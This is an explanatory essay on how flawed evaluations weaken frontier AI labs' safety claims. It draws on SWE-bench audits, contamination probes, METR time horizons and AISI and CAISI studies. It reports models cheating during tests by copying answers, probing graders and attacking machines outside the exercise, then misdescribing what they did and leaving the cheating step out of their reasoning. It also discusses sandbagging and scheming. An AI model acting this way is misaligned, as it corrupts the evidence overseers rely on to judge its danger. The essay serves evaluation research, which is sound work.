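# How one lab's discovery of an evaluation flaw should change other labs' safety claims

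## What does a safety claim rest on, and how can a faulty test undermine it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as designing a new pathogen or breaking into a well-defended computer network. The leading developers' public policies each set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. A model that scores below them can be released with ordinary protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and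 Google DeepMind (2025) runs what it calls early-warning evaluations against a similar set of levels.

These rules are only as reliable as the tests they depend on. A test can leak its answers, miscount results, or fail to draw out what a model can do. Developers use many of the same tests, so a fault that one company finds may undermine another company's claims, including claims about models already in public use.

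A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do when it tries, such as spotting the mistake in a laboratory protocol that made an experiment fail. A *propensity evaluation* measures what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its user or breaks rules while doing a job. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports a propensity evaluation in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

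The two kinds of test fit together as a product. The chance that a model sets out to do harm and succeeds is

P(harm) = P(the model tries) × P(harm, given that it tries).

Propensity evaluations give evidence about whether a model would try to cause harm, and capability evaluations about what would happen if it did. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) uses capability evaluations to estimate the chance of an unacceptable outcome if an AI system schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. When the danger is a human user with bad intentions, the attempt comes from the user, so the safety claim depends much more on the model's capabilities.

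### One claim, from threshold to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and claimed, among other things, that the model falls short of the Critical threshold in biology. According to Astra's system card (the long technical report that accompanies a release), the model would have to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of biological threat, or carry out the full engineering cycle with no human help, to meet that threshold.

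A company can hardly test for that directly, so OpenAI identified the steps it thinks hold an attacker back, such as designing a new pathogen. It then tested the model on four proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that require some of the same skills, and set a provisional pass mark for each.

| Proxy task | What the model must predict | Threshold | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a virus shell assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
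| SHP2 protein function | How single changes to a human protein affect its activity | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Which spike proteins work with which mammals' receptors | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations will appear next in a bacterial virus and the DNA it evolves alongside | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

In the packaging test, which Dyno Therapeutics developed, the model receives 5,000 virus-shell sequences with their measured packaging rates. It can also search the web and run Python code. It then predicts the rates for 1,100 sequences whose results it has not seen. The score is the rank correlation between its predictions and the laboratory measurements, so 1 would mean a perfect ordering. A simple baseline that uses an open protein model scores 0.288.

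The search tool and the Python environment are part of the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Choosing a good scaffold is part of *elicitation*, which means getting the best performance from a model through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. OpenAI trains its released models to refuse many requests in this area, so as part of its elicitation work it ran the other three tests on a "helpful-only" model as well.

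All four results fell short of the threshold, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology and should keep the safeguards for High. This reasoning is an *inability argument*: the model lacks the ability to cause a given harm, so releasing it does not create that risk.

An inability argument can form part of a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reader should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The paper sketches a possible safety case for an AI model. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million per year. The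 scope is a model open to anyone with a free account. The argument is that the model crosses none of a list of capability red lines, and the evidence includes evaluation reports and outside testers' findings.

The sketch also allows for the model to improve after release. It assumes a year of expected gains from prompts and scaffolds, plus some further training. Once the model has used up this allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. The allowance is a *safety margin*, the gap left between a measured result and the threshold to allow for error. Similarly, an engineer might design a bridge to hold forty tonnes but post a limit of thirty.

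*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works out the inability argument in more detail for cyberattacks. It moves from risk models to proxy tasks, then to the settings of each evaluation and the results, much as OpenAI did in biology. It also points out that current safety practice mostly leaves the argument implicit. System cards do too, so readers often have to piece the reasoning together themselves.

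People decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and advises management on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. For Astra, the group made its recommendation and management judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch.

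In 2024, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* reported that developers relied primarily on inability arguments. This is less true now. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* still placed that family of models below Critical in cybersecurity because they had been unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and Astra was released in September with a Critical rating and stronger safeguards. When an inability argument no longer holds, the developer has to make the harder case that it can control a dangerous model or that the model will not use its dangerous capabilities.

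But labs still rely on inability arguments for the most dangerous abilities, and some of these claims are close calls. Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, but admitted to "some uncertainty." EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and a related model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below that level.

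### Which way the error runs

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. Suppose an engineer learns that the thermometer behind a reactor's safety report reads ten degrees low. The reactor may be safe, but the report no longer shows that it is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) offers developers a checklist of defeaters. In one entry, which is very close to the problem of shared faults, a developer notices that evaluation methods comparable to its own have failed to bring out a capability, and so reconsiders its confidence in its own method.

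How much a defeater matters depends first on the direction of the error. Let *c* be the score a model would get on a perfect version of a test, *m* the measured score, *e* the error and *T* the threshold, so that *m* = *c* + *e*. In an inability argument, testers infer *c* < *T* from *m* < *T*. If the fault inflates scores, *e* is positive, so *c* is even lower than *m* and the conclusion holds. If the fault lowers scores, *e* is negative, and the conclusion holds only if the size of the error is less than the margin, *T* − *m*. Astra's margin on the packaging test was 0.072, so if a fault had lowered the measured correlation by that much, the model's true score would have been at the threshold.

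OpenAI's system card for Astra reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, even at the lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspected *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. This makes the perfect score weak evidence of Astra's ability, but it does little damage to the safety rating. OpenAI had already given Astra its most cautious rating, and Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a separate set of flaws that became known after Astra's training data ended.

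The opposite error appeared in a 60-question biology test that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific to cover the practical know-how behind biological threats. The threshold for High (not Critical) was 80%, and Astra scored 63.33%. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose by 16 questions to 90.00%. The true figure presumably lies between the two. Anyone who read only the raw score would have placed the model well below the threshold. OpenAI made the correction itself and treated Astra as High anyway.

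OpenAI described its evaluations in general as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since better prompts, longer runs or a different scaffold might reveal more. An inability argument needs an upper bound, because a lower bound can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. To get from a lower bound to an upper bound, developers usually rely on the safety margin and on the testers' confidence that they tried hard enough.

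In a propensity evaluation, the fault to worry about is one that makes the model look better than it is. Astra received half as many flags as Sol, but this could happen without any improvement in behaviour if the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. That is a real possibility, because OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. A monitor that raised too many false alarms would make the model look worse than it is, so a safety claim based on it would err on the side of caution.

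| Fault | How the model looks | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inflates a capability score | More able than it is | Boasts about ability fail; an inability argument stays cautious |
| Lowers a capability score | Less able than it is | An inability argument may hide a dangerous ability |
| Flatters a propensity result | Better behaved than it is | A claim of good conduct may hide a harmful tendency |

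In the table, high ability counts against safety, which is usually but not always right. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI argued that broad access would help defenders, partly because the models seemed better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them. That argument depends on a high score for defensive work, so a fault that inflated the score would weaken it. Whether an error in a score is harmless therefore depends on what the developer used the score for.

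### Why developers share faults

Public benchmarks are the most obvious way for a faulty test to affect several labs' results. The best-known example is SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs on which many developers have reported scores. OpenAI adopted four public benchmarks for Astra's cyber tests and found a fault in one of them, SEC-bench Pro. The public grader could not accurately trace an attack to its root cause in the code. OpenAI improved the grading and told the benchmark's maintainer, but the fault remains in scores already produced with the public grader, including those from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier.

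Developers also go to the same small group of outside testers. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, these included SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, the security lab Irregular, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies. A tester that works for several developers can reuse the same questions, grader and settings for each, and so repeat any mistakes in them. Outside testers also tend to be short of time. The UK institute noted that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its work on Astra. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and final report, according to the dates in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Rushed testing is more likely to miss an ability than to report one the model lacks.

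Methods spread between labs even when the tests are private. Developers reason from proxy tasks, set thresholds by asking experts, use AI models as graders, and have to decide how to treat refusals. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, while SecureBio excludes refused questions from the calculation. Two testers can therefore report different figures for the same answers, and a flaw in one rule doesn't necessarily affect results based on the other.

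Developers also train heavily on the same public internet data, so a benchmark whose answers are online can contaminate many companies' models at once. The known flaws in ExploitBench are public, and there is no reason to think only Astra is likely to have learned them.

Some faults do affect only one developer's test. OpenAI retired a protein-binding test partly because a variable name in the test environment contained "single_true", which some interim versions of the model used to work out that only one of the five candidates in each question was right. No other developer has that variable in that test. By the rule above, the leak did not threaten OpenAI's claim either, because a model that knew this could reach about 20% by guessing, below the 30% threshold, and Astra scored 0.0%. Other developers might learn from this that file names and settings can give away answers, but they would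 have to search their own tests to find out whether theirs do.

Suppose developer A publishes a flaw in a test, and developer B released a model some months ago, relying on a low score from the same test or a very similar one. The publication doesn't change how dangerous B's model is. B can search its own test records, while its regulator has whatever B chose or was required to file, and the public has a system card that reports the score. What should B, the regulator and the public each now believe about the model?

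## What do leaked answers, broken tasks and cheating do to a score?

The kind of flaw that A found determines what B, its regulator and the public should believe. B's model is probably more able than its score suggests if some tasks mark correct work as wrong, and less able if the answers leaked into the training data. If the model passed some tasks by *cheating*, which means passing by a shortcut that the task forbids or was not meant to allow, the score depends on how B counted those runs.

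In 2026, testers documented leaked answers, broken tasks and cheating in coding tests. Developers quote coding scores to sell their models, but OpenAI also uses them to track progress under its Preparedness Framework, where one concern is a model that could do AI research by itself.

### Tasks that correct work fails

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses bug reports that programmers had already dealt with in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. A grader then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit for the task only if every test passes.

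The tests can require things that the bug report never mentions, because a programmer wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI tried to remove tasks with this problem in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it soon became standard in release announcements. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flawed tasks.

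OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description left out. Another 5.1% had assorted problems.

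One task from a tool called Pylint shows how a narrow test works. The task is to make Pylint read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a function expects. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original fix dealt with three bug reports, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

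Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% is about 82, or 16.4% of the full 500, a calculation that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also makes. If correct work fails all 82, the highest honest score is 83.6%, about 14 tasks above the best model's 80.9%.

This ceiling is approximate. OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a lucky guess at a function name might pass a few of them. The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks the auditors examined, which were ones that o3 found hard. The other 362 tasks may have faults too, but because o3 passed them reliably, those faults most likely let bad solutions pass.

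A ceiling is dangerous for an inability argument. In the notation of the previous section, a perfect programmer would have *c* = 100% and *m* = 83.6%, so *e* is −16.4 points. If a developer had decided that it needed stronger safeguards once a model scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, no model, however able, could have reached that score honestly, and the developer could have kept reporting reassuring scores indefinitely. Below the ceiling, strong models get similar scores, so a big improvement in ability may raise the score by only a point or two.

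### Answers that leaked

The same audit found that scores could also be too high. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible, enough to add 6.2 percentage points to a score. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 correctly recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. It had apparently learned this from Django's public release notes.

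OpenAI then used its model GPT-5 to test automatically how far the problem went. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, the description, the hidden tests and the reference fix, which is the original programmer's change. It then questioned another model over 15 turns, varying its instructions and wording to draw out details of the task. After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific information the other model had produced, from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, a second judge checked every strong case for this. OpenAI's staff read the examples it published.

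OpenAI ran the probe on its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a snippet of the task description. Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's number and produced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI concluded that all three had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training.

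A model's recall of a fix is good evidence of contamination but a poor measure of it. OpenAI published striking examples, but no rate for each model or estimate of how many points each had gained. A model may also remember a fix that it could have worked out for itself. If a model recalls nothing, the prompt may have been poor.

*BenchChecker* (2026) identified contaminated tasks in SWE-bench Verified and removed them from the results of the ten best leaderboard entries. Scores fell by up to 11.8%. The drop was under 10% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour, but over 20% for every entry on tasks of one to four hours. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark with harder tasks, scores fell by up to 55.9%. Leaks therefore seem to inflate scores most on hard tasks, which are the tasks that tests of dangerous ability depend on.

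Researchers had already found such problems in 2024. That year, a team at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a fresh set of school arithmetic problems in the style of a public benchmark, and found that several families of models did worse on it than on the original. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites another 2024 study, which found that in nearly a third of successful fixes on SWE-bench, the bug report or its comments already contained the solution. The paper also suggests testing for memorisation by giving a model the same task in several separate sessions. Its solutions should vary a little if it works out the answer each time, and be the same if it remembers the answer.

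Broken tasks and leaked answers can sit in the same score. The measured result is then

*m* = *c* + (points gained from leaks) − (points lost to broken tasks),

and the total gives no sign of which error is larger. They are not independent either. OpenAI found that models which had seen a problem were more likely to pass its badly specified tests, because they already knew the unstated details. On such tasks, the benchmark rewards memory and penalises a fresh, correct solution. A model with a clean training record may look weaker than a less able rival.

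### The replacement had the same faults

In February, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI that has longer tasks in several programming languages and a public set of 731 tasks. The contamination probe had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had reproduced a whole fix from memory. The day after the announcement, a post on the forum LessWrong criticized the new benchmark under the title *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. One contributor to the discussion reported an audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

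OpenAI retracted its recommendation in July 2026. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had audited the tasks much as it had audited the older set. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the process. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and warned that flaws like these could misrepresent safety cases.

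If 30% of tasks were impossible, no model could score more than 70%, yet the best model scored 80.3%. This is partly because some broken tasks are too easy. Their tests check so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passes. The agents classed 4.1% of the benchmark as mainly this kind of task, and the engineers classed 9.4%. Without those tasks, about 23% or 25% of the benchmark has faults that should fail correct work, so the highest score a model could earn honestly rises to between 75% and 77%. The best model still passed some 26 to 37 more tasks than that. Luck may explain a few of these, and memory or copying may explain others.

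Scale AI and Reflection AI published a repaired version in October, and their results give a better idea of how large each error was. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. That is 66%, more than twice OpenAI's figure, but they counted every task that needed its own change, including 223 where they changed only the grading files. The new set has 642 tasks.

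Some of the repairs revealed ability that the old version had hidden. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, there were 18 that no model setup tested on the old version had solved. After the repairs, all the leading systems solved 15. In one of these, a program had to report the name of a Mac application. The old instructions led models to answer "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample", so every system failed for a reason unrelated to coding ability.

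Copying, by contrast, raised scores. The researchers found that one leading model had copied the reference fix from the public internet on 351 of the tasks it had solved. When they blocked its access, it still solved 237 of those tasks but failed the other 114, so copying had raised its score on the full benchmark by as much as 15.6 percentage points. The model could solve about two thirds of the copied tasks without copying, which matters for how testers should score cheating.

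On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. Copying during the test did not raise these scores, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that memorization may have, because the fixes were public before the companies trained the models.

### What other developers did with the news

Anthropic kept reporting both benchmarks after the February audit. Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, scored 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 80.8% for the previous version. That is 438 of the 500 tasks. If OpenAI's auditors were right that 82 tasks were broken, only 418 were sound, so Opus 4.7 must have passed at least 20 tasks that they thought correct work would usually fail. The model may have memorized the answers or been good at guessing the names a project's programmers would have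 used, or the auditors may have been too strict.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports SWE-Bench Pro scores of 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, quotes Anthropic's footnote that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in both benchmarks and a multilingual version. OpenAI put a similar note beside GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score when it launched the model that month. Ganhotra objects that the labs knew enough to put a warning on their headline scores but kept publishing them.

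The Chinese developer Z.AI claimed first place on SWE-Bench Pro for its model GLM-5.1, according to the software vendor Hyrax (9 July 2026). It is less clear whether Z.AI attached a warning, or what Google did in its own announcements. By September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) led with a score on a different coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Independent groups had also relied on the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had used it in a public dashboard meant to inform discussions of AI safety, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped it in mid-June, before OpenAI's retraction, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that when the firm switched to another test, GPT-5.5,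 running in OpenAI's coding scaffold, rose from 65 points to 76. It overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which scored 73, although neither model had changed.

Developers could avoid leaks by writing their own private tests. OpenAI, for example, announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, but nobody outside the company can check it for broken tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) attempts a compromise with 100 tasks that working engineers wrote from scratch. It withholds 76 of them and checks all 100 for overlap with 93 public datasets.

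### Cheating during the test

The model fetched the 351 copied fixes during the test, unlike the leaks that OpenAI's probe found. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from contamination of the training data. It can happen even when the benchmark was written after the model was trained. Retraining the model would not prevent it, but cutting off the model's internet access often does.

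In late 2025, CAISI searched its stored test records for cheating. Successful cheating was fairly rare. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, GPT-5 passed by finding a published answer three times and o3 once. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five by writing code that satisfied the tests without fixing the bug, and o3 looked up newer versions of the code twice. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model CAISI checked on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once, and none guessed right.

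The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more systematic study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, in July 2026. It used AISI's cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Each test has a defined scope and rules, and no one prompted the models to cheat. An AI monitor read the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning and actions, and flagged any step that was outside the scope or against the rules. The researchers refined the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how much it missed.

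All five models tried to. The rates come from the institute's charts, as reproduced in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*:

| Model | Developer | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

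Some models searched for solutions online, and others probed the grading software or attacked machines outside the exercise. One model tried to reach the institute's own systems from the open internet.

These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked, and they are lower bounds because the monitor misses some attempts. AISI reads the transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and as far as it knows, no model has raised its reported score by cheating. A tester who ran the same models without this review could report scores that are wrong by several points. If every attempt by GPT-5.4 had worked and gone unnoticed, its pass rate could have been up to 14.1 points too high, plus the effect of any attempts the monitor missed.

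It is unclear whether more capable models will cheat more. AISI saw no clear trend and thinks the details of a model's training matter more, but five models from two companies is a small sample. However, NIST's *Background* to the CAISI work (NIST is CAISI's parent agency) mentions an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered common benchmarks so that no honest solution existed. They found that more capable models generally cheated more. The results may differ because cheating was the only way to pass in that experiment. Even if more capable models don't cheat more often, they may hide it better.

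AISI tried the easiest check, asking the model, and found that models did not consistently report what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Reading the models' reasoning was not enough either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 had written no reasoning for the cheating step in 87% of cases, since it decides when to reason at length. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether the step would be cheating, and the model then took it.

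CAISI argues that the model's intentions don't matter for measurement. If a model gets the answer in a way the tester did not intend, the test has measured something else, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. Unintended solutions also distort comparisons between developers, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions will score lower than an equally able one that doesn't.

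### One model, three results

In June 2026, the choice of how to score cheating runs changed a published result by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to measure its *time horizon*.

A time horizon measures a model's ability in human working time. METR records how long people with the right skills take to do a large set of software tasks, then has the model attempt the same tasks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run. A model with a two-hour horizon is equally likely to complete or fail a task that takes people two hours, and might take only five minutes either way.

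To find that point, METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. A good estimate of *h* needs tasks on both sides of it, some that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails.

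METR normally counts any run with cheating as a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this gave a score of 11.3 hours of human work. But METR had detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold, so it also tried other ways of counting the cheating runs.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
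| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are typical of the rest |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR trusts | The shortcut is as good as a solution |

The estimates are so far apart partly because the suite contains few long tasks. METR had enlarged it that January from 170 tasks to 228, dropping or correcting some that were confusing or easy to game, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. If the model passes most of these, the suite has hardly any task length at which it fails half the time, so the curve has to extend beyond the data to reach that point. If the same runs count as failures, the curve reaches it within the suite's range. When METR left those runs out, several of the most informative long tasks had no results.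 The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement, and each of the assumptions in the table is doubtful. Results from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro give a reason to doubt the assumption behind METR's usual rule. A model that had copied 351 solutions on that benchmark could do 237 of those tasks without help. This was a different model and benchmark, but it shows that a model may take a shortcut on a task it could do without one. Counting every shortcut as a success is too generous, since in one task Sol had extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer.

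The usual rule makes sense for comparing models by what they have shown they can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos by that standard. But an inability argument needs an upper bound on the model's ability, and 11.3 hours is closer to a lower bound. A developer who treated it as Sol's limit would be assuming that Sol cheated only where it would otherwise have failed.

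METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI progress. This is a reasonable fallback, but it replaces METR's own measurement with results that METR did not produce and that may also be flawed.

If a model passes a cybersecurity exercise by breaking into the machine that runs it, the tester has good reason to reject the result as a solution. But the model has still shown some skill at breaking into computers, which is the ability the developer's threshold concerns. Recording the run only as a failure would discard evidence of a dangerous ability.

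Longer tasks would help with the gap in the data. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. In the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

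### What another developer has to check

A broken task is broken for every developer that used the benchmark, so one good audit can serve them all if they know which tasks failed it. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its findings without labels for individual tasks, so B cannot just remove the broken ones. It can run its model on a repaired set, or carry out its own *task audit*, starting with the tasks that its model failed and asking engineers whether a reasonable solution would have passed.

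B can then work out how much the fault could have lowered its model's score. Suppose the model scored 60% against a threshold of 75%, and the engineers find that broken tasks that the model failed make up 20% of the test. The true score could be as high as 80%, so B cannot use the result to argue that its model is below the threshold. If those tasks made up only 5% of the test, the true score could be at most 65%, and the argument would still hold.

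Contamination depends on the model as well as the benchmark. OpenAI probed one model from each of three companies and found leaks in all three, so any developer that trains on public code has reason to suspect the same of its own model. B has to run a *memorisation probe* on its model to find out. It should then report a second score without the tasks the model has memorised, as Ganhotra recommends. A clean result does not prove that nothing leaked, so a score on new, unpublished tasks is a useful comparison. The check is most urgent where B's claim relies on a high score, as OpenAI's argument about helping defenders did.

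Cheating varies even more from one developer to another. METR thinks the instructions and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so B cannot use the cheating rate from A's tests, even for the same model. Test settings matter too. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without, and discovered this only by reading transcripts.

B therefore has to do the *transcript review*. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using AI reviewers and having people check what they flag, since reading everything by hand takes too long and spot checks can miss rare behaviour. CAISI got better results when it gave the reviewers the intended solution, and when it started with reviewers that flagged too much and then narrowed the criteria. The rules given to the tested models also have to be clear. CAISI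 found that it had forbidden some research that a human security expert would normally do, and had never told models that they couldn't look up answers to the Cybench exercises.

Once B has found the cheating runs, it can calculate its score under each of METR's rules. If the model stays below the threshold even when every shortcut counts as a success, the cheating does not weaken the inability argument. If the model crosses the threshold, B needs to remove the shortcuts and rerun the tasks where the model cheated.

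## What does a low score show if testing was weak or the model held back?

Suppose B repairs the broken tasks, finds no leaks and deals with the cheating. Its model's low score can still be misleading. The testers may have failed to get the model's best performance, which is *under-elicitation*, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which is *sandbagging*. If *u* is the number of points lost to weak testing and *s* the number the model held back, then

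*m* = *c* − *u* − *s*.

Both errors are dangerous for an inability argument because they make the model look less capable than it is. Testers can reduce *u* by working harder, but this may have no effect on *s*.

### How testers bring out more ability

A language model by itself only produces text. If it has to solve a hacking exercise in one reply, it can't run the program it is attacking, so it can't test its answer and fix an error as small as one wrong character. With tools such as a debugger and a Python environment, it can try an input, check the result and correct the mistake.

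Repeated attempts help because models are inconsistent. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a *p* = 10% chance of completing a task usually fails in a single run, but its chance of at least one success is 65% in ten attempts and 88% in twenty. Whether testers should count a success that takes many attempts depends on the type of harm. A hacker can try twenty exploits and see which one works, but someone with twenty laboratory protocols for a pathogen can't quickly check which one is right.

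Testers also decide how long a model can work, usually by capping the number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. A higher cap gives the model more room to plan, check results and recover from errors. Finally, testers with enough access can train the model further on similar tasks, which may remove refusals and bad habits and get it to use skills it already has.

A low score sets only a lower bound on ability, because it depends on the tools, budget and instructions that the testers chose. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that METR treats its own time horizons as reasonable lower bounds for this reason. It also objects to comparisons in which each team tests a different model with its own best scaffold, because the scores then mix the model's ability with the scaffold's quality. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, cites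 a 2024 METR result in which the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version on some multi-step tasks.

### Two low results that outsiders overturned

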